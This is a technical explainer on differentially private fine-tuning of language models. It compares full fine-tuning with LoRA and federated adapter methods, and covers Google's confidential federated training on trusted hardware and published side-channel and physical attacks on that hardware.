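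The privacy budget is the same in all three rows. *DP-SAPF* (2026), a paper on generating images privately, states a theorem that full fine-tuning and LoRA satisfy the same guarantee if the cap, noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps stay the same. Singhal and colleagues state a lemma that seems to contradict this, in which epsilon grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Their lemma would hold if the total length of the noise stayed fixed as the model grew, because each entry would then get less noise. DP-SGD instead fixes the noise per entry, so training fewer parameters can improve accuracy but not the guarantee.

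### Long noise can be harmless

The length of the noise vector is a poor measure of the damage it does. The length grows with the number of parameters, but the standard deviation along any one direction stays at 0.001. The noise harms the model only in directions where the loss curves.

Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 along 100 directions and is flat along all the others. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every entry raises the expected loss by ½ × 100 × 0.001², or 0.00005. If the loss had the same curvature along all seven billion directions, the increase would be 3,500.

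Li, Tramer and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* that private fine-tuning of pretrained models tends not to get worse as the number of parameters grows, so full fine-tuning was competitive with methods that train only a few parameters. A theoretical sequel, *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022), offers an explanation. The usual error bounds grow with the number of parameters, but the sequel's bound depends instead on how large the gradients are outside their main directions. If they are small there, the bound does not depend on the size of the model. Gradients from fine-tuning language models behave in much this way, although the proof covers only convex losses.

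*Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, published at the same conference, supported training fewer parameters. Its private versions of adapter-like methods were more accurate and more private than earlier private algorithms, and they needed less computation. The two findings are compatible, since a method can beat older ones for reasons other than its number of parameters. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which fine-tunes medical chatbots, gives one such reason. DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every example, and these gradients take up less memory with LoRA, so developers can use larger batches.

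In pretraining from scratch, by contrast, McKenna and colleagues found that the best private model is much smaller than the best non-private one, partly because a small model leaves more computing for large batches. A model that starts from random weights probably also has to learn in many more directions than one adapting to a new task.

### What newer tests found

In *DP-SelFT*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA under the same privacy budgets, with *δ* = 10<sup>−5</sup>. They trained on only 1,024 records, about as many as a clinic might have, and averaged accuracy over four sentiment, inference and paraphrase tasks.

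| Model | *ε* | All parameters | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 1 | 73.0 | 71.3 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 5 | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 10 | 75.1 | 76.0 |
| OPT-350M | 1 | 59.9 | 56.2 |
| OPT-350M | 5 | 65.0 | 58.4 |
| OPT-350M | 10 | 67.3 | 60.0 |

Full fine-tuning beat LoRA at every privacy budget on OPT-350M, and the results on RoBERTa-Large were mixed. At a budget of 1, where the noise is strongest, LoRA was behind on both models. It should have had its largest advantage there if the total length of the noise were decisive.

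Larger models also did better despite getting more noise. With a privacy budget of 5, full fine-tuning on MNLI reached 57.5% with DistilRoBERTa, 71.0% with RoBERTa-Base and 77.7% with RoBERTa-Large. Larger models usually do better without privacy protection too, so these results show only that the extra noise didn't cancel their advantage.

Sha and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected loss after one private step that explains why training fewer parameters can help or hurt. If *g* is the clipped gradient, *s* the standard deviation of the noise per entry, *η* the learning rate and *β* the steepest curvature of the loss *F*, then

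$$\mathbb{E}[F(\theta^+)] \le F(\theta) - \eta\langle\nabla F, g\rangle + \frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\lVert g\rVert^2 + \frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\,d\,s^2$$

Freezing parameters reduces *d*, which shrinks the last term, but it also shrinks the second term, which measures progress on the task. When Sha and colleagues varied the number of trained layers in RoBERTa, accuracy peaked at 15 layers, declined slowly above that, and collapsed below about nine. The bound is pessimistic for large models because it assumes the steepest curvature in every direction.

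### Multiplying two noisy matrices

Adapters have a problem of their own. LoRA's correction to a weight matrix is the product *BA*, and private training adds noise to both matrices:

$$(B+N_B)(A+N_A) = BA + BN_A + N_BA + N_BN_A$$

Suppose *A* and *B* are single numbers instead of matrices, both equal to 1. If the noise adds 0.1 to each, their product is 1.21 instead of 1, and only 0.01 of the 0.21 error comes from multiplying noise by noise. If the noise adds 2 to each, the product is 9, and multiplying noise by noise causes half of the error of 8.

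For an *m* by *n* weight matrix, an adapter of rank *r* and noise of standard deviation *σ* in every entry of *A* and *B*, the last term has an expected squared length of *mnrσ*<sup>4</sup>, compared with *mnσ*<sup>2</sup> for noise added directly to the full matrix. The last term alone is therefore larger than the full-matrix noise when *σ* exceeds 1/√*r*, which is 0.25 at rank 16. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports this crossover for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix. Weak noise changed the weights less when added to the LoRA adapter than when added to the full matrix, and strong noise changed them more.

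Xu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FedLoRA*, measured how this noise depends on the adapter's width, or rank. Each client clips its finished matrices and adds noise before sending them. On LLaMA-2-7B, the variance of the noise in the product of the matrices was 37.9 at rank 8 and doubled with every doubling of the rank, reaching 605.8 at rank 128. A wider adapter can learn more, but it also gets more noise. At rank 32, the variance was also higher for the larger model, at 238 with 13 billion parameters and 151 with seven billion.

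The noise-times-noise term should matter less in DP-SGD, which adds noise to gradients. The learning rate scales that noise down before it reaches the matrices, so the product is tiny after one step and builds up only over many steps.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* describes a way to increase the effect of noisy adapters on the model. LoRA multiplies *BA* by a factor proportional to a setting called alpha, which the researchers raised from 32 to 512 for private training. This adds no noise to the gradients, but it magnifies both what was learned and the noise already in *A* and *B*.

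### Training one matrix at a time

Training only one matrix is the surest way to avoid multiplying noise by noise. FFA-LoRA does this by freezing *A*. Fed-SB, by Singhal and colleagues, trains only a small matrix between two frozen ones. They fine-tuned BERT-base with three clients on SNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score about 33%.

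| Method | Numbers sent (thousands) | *ε* = 1 | *ε* = 5 | *ε* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated LoRA | 1,182 | 49.6 | 48.5 | 61.0 |
| FedEx-LoRA and FLoRA | 3,541 | 67.4 | 72.9 | 74.3 |
| FFA-LoRA | 592 | 70.1 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| Fed-SB, rank 32 | 27 | 70.3 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| Fed-SB, rank 64 | 101 | 73.8 | 76.3 | 75.9 |

Fed-SB at rank 64 was the most accurate method at every privacy budget tested, and it beat plain LoRA by 24 points at a budget of 1. Singhal and colleagues attribute this to its having few parameters and no multiplied noise.

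The table suggests that other causes matter more. FedEx-LoRA trains the same two noisy matrices as plain LoRA but corrects the error from averaging them separately, and this alone raised accuracy by 18 points at a budget of 1. Plain LoRA also reached 66.5% when a single computer trained on all the data, so most of its federated failure came from averaging. The number of parameters made little difference. Fed-SB at rank 32 sent 22 times fewer numbers than FFA-LoRA and scored almost the same. At rank 64, it sent almost four times as many as at rank 32 and did better.

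In LA-LoRA, Liu and colleagues keep both matrices trainable, but a client updates *B* in one local step and *A* in the next, so no single step multiplies fresh noise by fresh noise. The noise left in *B* still multiplies the noise that the next step adds to *A*, so alternating doesn't remove the noise-by-noise term altogether. They also smooth each noisy gradient by replacing every entry with a weighted average of itself and its four nearest neighbours. This roughly halves the noise per entry but also blurs the gradient. Smoothing doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because it uses only the already noisy gradient.

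The experiments used 20 clients, four of which took part in each of 100 rounds. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa-Base at a privacy budget of 1. In RoLoRA, the clients train *A* and *B* in alternate rounds.

| Method | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 90.7 | 84.1 | 83.5 | 79.9 |
| FFA-LoRA | 91.1 | 85.1 | 84.3 | 81.1 |
| RoLoRA | 92.3 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| LA-LoRA | 92.7 | 88.7 | 85.3 | 82.4 |

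With Llama-2-7B, the average over the same tasks was 89.4% for LA-LoRA and 88.1% for plain LoRA. These gains are much smaller than the 16.83 points highlighted in the abstract, which come from an image model. They also have little to do with privacy, since in a test where the clients' data differed more, LA-LoRA beat plain LoRA by an average of 2.4 points with a privacy budget of 1 and 2.5 points with no noise. Every method in the comparison trains adapters, so the study doesn't show whether adapters beat full fine-tuning.

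The accuracies Liu and colleagues report look far better than those of Mehmood and colleagues, who protected everything a client holds, but Liu and colleagues protect only single records. Their privacy budget, epsilon, also applies only to outsiders. For the server, which sees each client's update, their theorem multiplies epsilon by √(*N*/*q*), where *N* is the number of clients and *q* the share taking part in each round. With 20 clients and a share of 0.2, an epsilon of 1 becomes 10.

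Noise can reduce accuracy more in federated training than in training on a single computer. On CIFAR-100, plain LoRA with a privacy budget of 3 reached 76.1% accuracy on a single computer but 45.4% in a federation whose clients held very different images. Without noise, the federation reached 90.6%.

### How much a large model loses

The largest private model in these comparisons is LLaMA-2-7B, used in both the DP-FedLoRA and LA-LoRA experiments. In the DP-FedLoRA experiments, twenty clients, two per round, fine-tuned it to follow instructions, with adapters of rank 32, a cap of 0.1 and a budget of 25. Averaged over seven federated algorithms, the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell from 44.2% without noise to 42.2% with it. The score fell from 39.0% to 37.8% on BBH, which tests reasoning, and from 35.6% to 22.7% on CRASS, which has questions about what would have happened in a different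 situation. The CRASS result is uncertain because nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/44, which suggests that the test had only 44 questions.

The researchers conclude that the method protects data well with little loss of accuracy, but a privacy budget of 25 lets an outcome become up to 72 billion times as likely when one record is added. Their formula sets the noise for sending one matrix once, while an average client took part in about 20 of the 200 rounds and sent many matrices in each. If 25 is the budget for one matrix, the total is much higher. The comparison leaves out the model before fine-tuning, so the small drops on MMLU and BBH could mean either that private training did little harm or that it barely changed the model.

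### Choosing which entries to send

Clients could also reduce the noise by sending only the largest entries of their updates and adding noise only to those, but the positions of these entries would still leak information. Adding noise to the values doesn't hide the positions. If only Mrs Keller's note mentions a rare drug, a list of positions that includes the drug's embedding row is enough to break the privacy guarantee.

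Choosing positions at random uses none of the privacy budget, but it doesn't raise the update's signal-to-noise ratio. If a client keeps a random 1% of the entries, the kept part of a typical gradient is about a tenth as long as the whole, and the noise added to it shrinks by the same factor. The developers can then lower the cap on the update's length to a tenth, which cuts the noise per entry by a factor of ten, but each entry is sent only once in 100 rounds on average. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, one measurement with a tenth of the noise would be exactly as accurate as the average of 100 measurements with the full noise.

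Sending less therefore reduces the harm from noise only if the entries sent hold more than their proportional share of the useful signal. If the largest 1% of entries held half of the gradient's squared length, they would keep 71% of its length, while the noise added to them would be only a tenth as long as the noise added to the full gradient.

Clients can look for those entries without using any privacy budget by computing gradients on public text and agreeing on the positions that are largest there. How well this works depends on how closely the public text resembles the private text. Clients can also use part of the budget to choose positions from the private data. In FedSel, each client adds its own noise, using a tenth of each round's budget to pick one of its largest entries and the rest to send the value. When Xu and colleagues, who built the three-server system Clover, tested FedSel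 on handwritten digits, it reached only about 70% accuracy after 5,000 rounds with a total budget of 10,000, which is too large to provide useful protection.

Sha and colleagues made private selection use much less of the privacy budget by choosing whole layers. A commercial language model first writes candidate texts from a general prompt, such as a request for a film review. Each private record counts as a vote for the candidate most similar to it, and noise is added to the vote counts to protect them. A second noisy vote labels the winning candidates. With the default settings, the whole process uses 0.3 of the privacy budget. The developers can then test any number of layer groups on the winning texts without using more of the budget. In each test, they disturb the updates in the most harmful way that noise of the expected size could, and they keep the layers that remain most accurate.

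This method beat full fine-tuning by 0.4 to 2.4 points on average across the two models and three privacy budgets. Choosing the layers with the largest gradients worked less well, reaching 74.0% accuracy with RoBERTa-Large on MNLI at a budget of 1, compared with 76.3% for training every layer and 77.0% for the paper's method. A large gradient can mark a layer that is useful for the task but also easily damaged by noise. Using more of the privacy budget to select layers can lower accuracy because it leaves less for training. With a total budget of 5, raising the share for selection from 0.5 to 1 lowered accuracy on MNLI from 79.9% to 78.8%. These tests cover one organisation that holds all the records, and a federation would also need a way to add up the votes secretly.

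Clover uses none of its privacy budget to select which entries to send, because it hides their positions from each of its servers and adds noise to every entry of the total. It therefore reduces bandwidth but not noise, and the noise term in its error bound grows with the full number of parameters rather than the number sent. Xu and colleagues tested it by training image models with 100 clients, ten per round. The privacy budgets were 6.59 for handwritten digits (MNIST), 9.89 for pictures of clothing and 11.96 for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. On all three, Clover started slightly slower but matched ordinary DP-FedAvg, which sends every entry.

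On MNIST, Clover reached about 97% accuracy when clients sent 0.5% of their entries. A method that sent a random 0.5% and added noise only to those entries reached about 80%, although its noise was about one-fourteenth as long. With 431,080 parameters, a cap of 0.1 and a noise multiplier of 0.8, Clover's noise in each round had a length of about 5, while the average update was at most 0.1 long. The model still learned well, which supports the view that long noise can be harmless.

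These results come from small image models, and each client held a random share of the same data. The privacy guarantee is also weaker than it looks from epsilon alone, because Xu and colleagues set *δ* to one divided by the number of clients, or 0.01, and real protection requires a much smaller *δ*.

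## Can protected hardware ease the trade-off?

Most of the schemes so far limit what clients send or hide it with noise. In Google's newest system for training keyboard models, phones instead send the training data itself, encrypted, and only a published program running on protected hardware can decrypt it. The program adds noise once to the combined contributions, which reduces accuracy less than having each phone add its own.

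The hardware is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Google uses AMD and Intel versions that protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory. In a process called attestation, it also signs a report containing a fingerprint of the software it loaded. The signing key traces back to the chip maker, so anyone who receives the report can check which program is running before sending it data.

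### Google's system, step by step

In Google's older system, phones computed the gradients, which limited models to between 10 and 20 million parameters. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) reported more than 30 keyboard models trained this way, with privacy budgets between 0.994 and 13.69 and a *δ* of one in ten billion. But Google's server added the noise, and users could not check that it did. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) explains that when phones added the noise themselves in another project, it was too weak for a meaningful formal guarantee.

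*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) proposed the design that Google now uses. The company first used it for statistics, such as finding new words that people type, which Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) announced in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues extended it to training models, in six steps:

1. A developer writes the training program in Python. Google puts it in an access policy, along with fingerprints of the software allowed to run it, and publishes the policy in a public log.
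2. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which also runs on protected hardware. It checks that the log lists both the key service's software and the policy.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties it to the policy and uploads it once.
4. When training starts, a protected machine asks for the decryption key. The key service compares the machine's attestation report with the policy and releases the key only if they match.
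5. That machine runs the program and shares the work with other protected machines, after checking their reports too. The program limits each phone's contribution and adds noise.
6. Only the noised models leave the protected hardware in readable form.

The key service also prevents the operator from repeating a round to get a second result with fresh noise, because averaging many such results would cancel the noise. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It can restart from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier, because it has already released the model from round 200.

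A phone can check only that a program is public, not that it protects privacy, so the protection depends on outsiders reading the code. Daly and colleagues print an example policy with a line that stops the program if its privacy budget would exceed a fixed limit. Operators can load unpublished settings while the program runs, so a reader also has to check that the guarantee holds for any settings.

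The phones send more information than before but fewer bytes. A gradient for a model with ten million parameters takes 40 megabytes at 32 bits per number, while a thousand typed words take a few kilobytes.

### Why the same budget buys more accuracy

The privacy budget depends on how often one phone can contribute. In the old system, phones joined when they were charging and on Wi-Fi, at most once every six days. Google had to plan for the phones that joined most often. In the new system, the server has all the uploads before training starts, so it can schedule them evenly.

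Training for an English model was planned to run for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each, drawing on 11.8 million uploads. That takes 32.5 million contributions. The program uses every upload once before reusing any, which takes about 1,820 rounds, so no phone has to contribute more than three times.

| Over 5,000 rounds | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds one phone can join | 8 | 3 |
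| Fewest rounds between two contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for a zCDP budget of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

If a phone's contributions don't interfere with each other, the zCDP budget they use adds up, so going from eight contributions to three cuts the necessary noise by a factor of √(8/3), or 1.63. The actual reduction was a factor of 1.85, and the rest probably comes from the wider spacing between contributions. Google's training algorithm adds noise that partly cancels out from one round to the next. This helps the model, but contributions from the same phone then use more of the budget when they are close together.

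The new system also reaches more people. For the Japanese model described earlier, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days. It never offered work to another 20.5 million available phones, and 6.5 million received work but could not finish it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them in the training that followed. Training took 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each, so most phones contributed only once. The old system favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular times, so the new model should represent users more evenly.

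Google then tested English models on real users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best model from the new system had a zCDP budget of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use, recalculated for the same noise method. With a *δ* of one in ten billion, these convert to an epsilon of about 4.7 and 8.3. So, apart from the small allowance *δ*, one person's data can make an outcome at most about 100 times as likely, compared with about 4,000 times before. Typing speed and the share of words people corrected stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

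Google used the whole gain in this test for privacy, so the result doesn't show that users got better suggestions. The epsilon of 4.7 falls between the values Google Research calls reasonable (10) and strong (1), and some older models had budgets below 1. More importantly, outsiders can now check how the noise is added.

### What users still have to trust

The largest model trained on the new system so far has ten million parameters, no more than the models the old system could train on phones. The hospital model is about 800 times larger. Daly and colleagues expect much larger models to need graphics processors (GPUs) in the protected machines and faster communication between them.

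The privacy guarantee also covers only what the program releases, but the operator can observe other things, called side channels. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, found two of them in Google's platform. Suppose the program counts which apps people use on which kind of phone, and an attacker uses fake phones to fill five of the categories. The encrypted message between two protected machines is 190 bytes long if the victim's data fall into one of those five, and 217 bytes long if they fall into a new category, which adds a row. The attacker can therefore tell whether the victim's data fall into one of the five categories without decrypting the message.

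The team fixed this leak by padding each message with a random number of extra bytes, calculated to satisfy differential privacy. They also proposed a fix for a similar leak through how much memory a program uses. Leaks through message timing and memory access patterns remain open problems. The two fixes cover only counting and adding, not model training.

Memory access patterns could reveal a lot about the text a language model processes. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SNPeek* that the operator of an AMD machine can follow which 4-kilobyte page of memory a protected program touches, and in some cases which 64-byte block. If each token's row in the embedding table holds 512 numbers at 32 bits, it takes up 2 kilobytes, so the page alone narrows a token down to about two candidates. Both teams tested programs that count or look things up, so it is unclear how much an operator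 could learn during training. Programs can hide their access patterns by moving data around in memory, but this takes extra time and memory.

Zhang and colleagues also built a channel that sent data out of a protected machine at 497 kilobits, or roughly 30,000 tokens, per second. The channel needs a cooperating program inside the machine, which Google's published policies are meant to prevent. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) developed similar tools for Intel's hardware in *TDXRay*. AMD and Intel do not promise to stop side-channel attacks through memory pages and caches, and expect software developers to deal with them.

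Someone with physical access to the server can do more. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory with a device they built from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same output, and they used these repetitions to recover the key that certifies the machine's attestation reports. With that key, an attacker can sign a report for a computer that has no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different computer.

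Chip makers consider physical attacks out of scope, and Intel has indicated that it can't fix this attack with an update to existing processors. Google runs the servers in its system, so phone owners still have to trust Google not to tamper with them and the chip makers not to vouch for false reports.

If any of these protections fails, the consequences are worse than in ordinary federated learning, because the attacker gets the training data directly without having to reconstruct them from a gradient. The keys are meant to expire after a set period, such as 30 days, but this isn't guaranteed. The data also leave the device, which conflicts with the usual definition of federated learning. Google had already proposed a new definition in 2024, based on clients' control over how their data are used.

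Google doesn't rely on protected hardware alone for some other uses. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding new side channels. Their system for statistics therefore combines the hardware with a form of secure aggregation, so no server decrypts any one person's data. This works for sums, but to train a model this way, phones would have to compute the gradients themselves, which would bring back the limit on model size.

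### Proving that a company added the noise

Attestation can also help when the company already holds the data. A company that promises differential privacy has a reason to add less noise than it promised, because less noise gives a better model and outsiders can't easily tell. The company could prove mathematically that it followed the procedure, but such proofs can make training more than 1,000 times slower even for a model with ten million parameters. Training entirely inside a protected CPU is 8.0 to 9.2 times slower than training on a GPU.

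*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between an unprotected GPU and a protected processor. The GPU computes and clips the gradients, while the processor keeps the official copy of the model, generates the noise and checks a random 10% of the steps by repeating them. The GPU has to submit each result before it has access to the noise or to the processor's decision on whether to check that step. Because GPUs and ordinary processors round numbers differently, the processor accepts small differences but stops the training if their running total grows too large.

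With GPT-2 and RoBERTa, this made private training 4.4% to 14.9% slower. A company that cheats in 50 steps escapes detection with probability 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. A company that cheats in only a few steps will often get away with it, and in the worst case this weakens the guarantee considerably. If it cheats in *M* of *T* steps on a dataset of *N* records, the privacy budget can grow to about

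$$\varepsilon' \approx \varepsilon\sqrt{1+\frac{M}{T}\,(4N^2-1)}$$

With 1,000 records, cheating in 0.5% of the steps raises a privacy budget of 2 to about 280. Ge and colleagues argue that this worst case requires a company to target a single person, which wouldn't improve the model. When they cheated to improve accuracy instead, 50 steps gained less than one point on all but one task, and two membership inference attacks on smaller models found no additional leakage. These results are reassuring if the company only wants a better model, but they don't cover a company that wants to expose somebody.

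The GPU also holds the training data unencrypted, so although the method shows users of the finished model that the company added noise, it doesn't hide their data from the company.

### Could a few hospitals train a large model this way?

Hospitals that want to hide their notes from whoever runs the server would need GPUs with their own protection, which recent Nvidia processors have. GPUs compute at full speed in this mode, and the slowdown comes from sending commands and data over protected links. Two companies that work with this technology have measured the slowdown, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) and *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). All the tests used eight GPUs.

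| Test | Model | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, training | 41 and 43 billion parameters | B200 | 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean, full fine-tuning | Llama 3.3 70B | B300 | 21% |
| Verma and Drean, LoRA | Llama 3.3 70B | B300 | 30% |
| Verma and Drean, full fine-tuning | Gemma 4 31B | H200 | 18% |
| Verma and Drean, LoRA | Gemma 4 31B | H200 | 32% |

Adapters lose more speed because each step involves less computation but about the same overhead. In an earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured a far larger slowdown of up to 41.6 times on four GPUs, which they reduced to about three times by sending gradients in larger batches. Their setup encrypted every message between GPUs. Verma and Drean tested H200s, which belong to the same generation, but left the links between GPUs unencrypted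 and isolated the GPUs as a group.

One protected machine with eight GPUs is therefore enough to fine-tune a model much larger than the one in the hospital study. Three hospitals could each upload 600 notes, about a megabyte of text, instead of sending a 168-megabyte adapter update every round. The server would have no individual updates to attack, and the hospitals would not see intermediate models unless the program released them. Adding the noise once, to the total, would also reduce it by a factor of 1.7 compared with the earlier example, where each hospital added its own.

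The hospitals would gain less from better scheduling than Google did, because they are nearly always online and have few patients. If 1,800 patients supply 1,000 batches of 180, each patient contributes 100 times on average, however well the server spaces out the contributions, and the noise would still have to hide all of them.

The hospitals would also have to agree on who runs the machine. If one hospital ran it, the others would have to trust that hospital not to attach a $1,000 device to the memory. A cloud provider would be more neutral, but it would also have physical access. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of protected hardware now check that a machine is in a known data centre. Regulators view federated learning favourably partly because records stay where they are, so hospitals would probably need new legal advice before uploading encrypted notes.

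None of these studies combined all the parts. The GPU tests didn't include differential privacy, which would slow training further, and Google's system hasn't yet used GPUs. Hospitals that don't want to upload their notes could use Ge and colleagues' method on their own computers. Each hospital would train on its own GPU, and its protected processor would give the other hospitals evidence that the hospital had added the promised noise. The notes would stay in the hospital, but the federation would have to accept the larger amount of noise.
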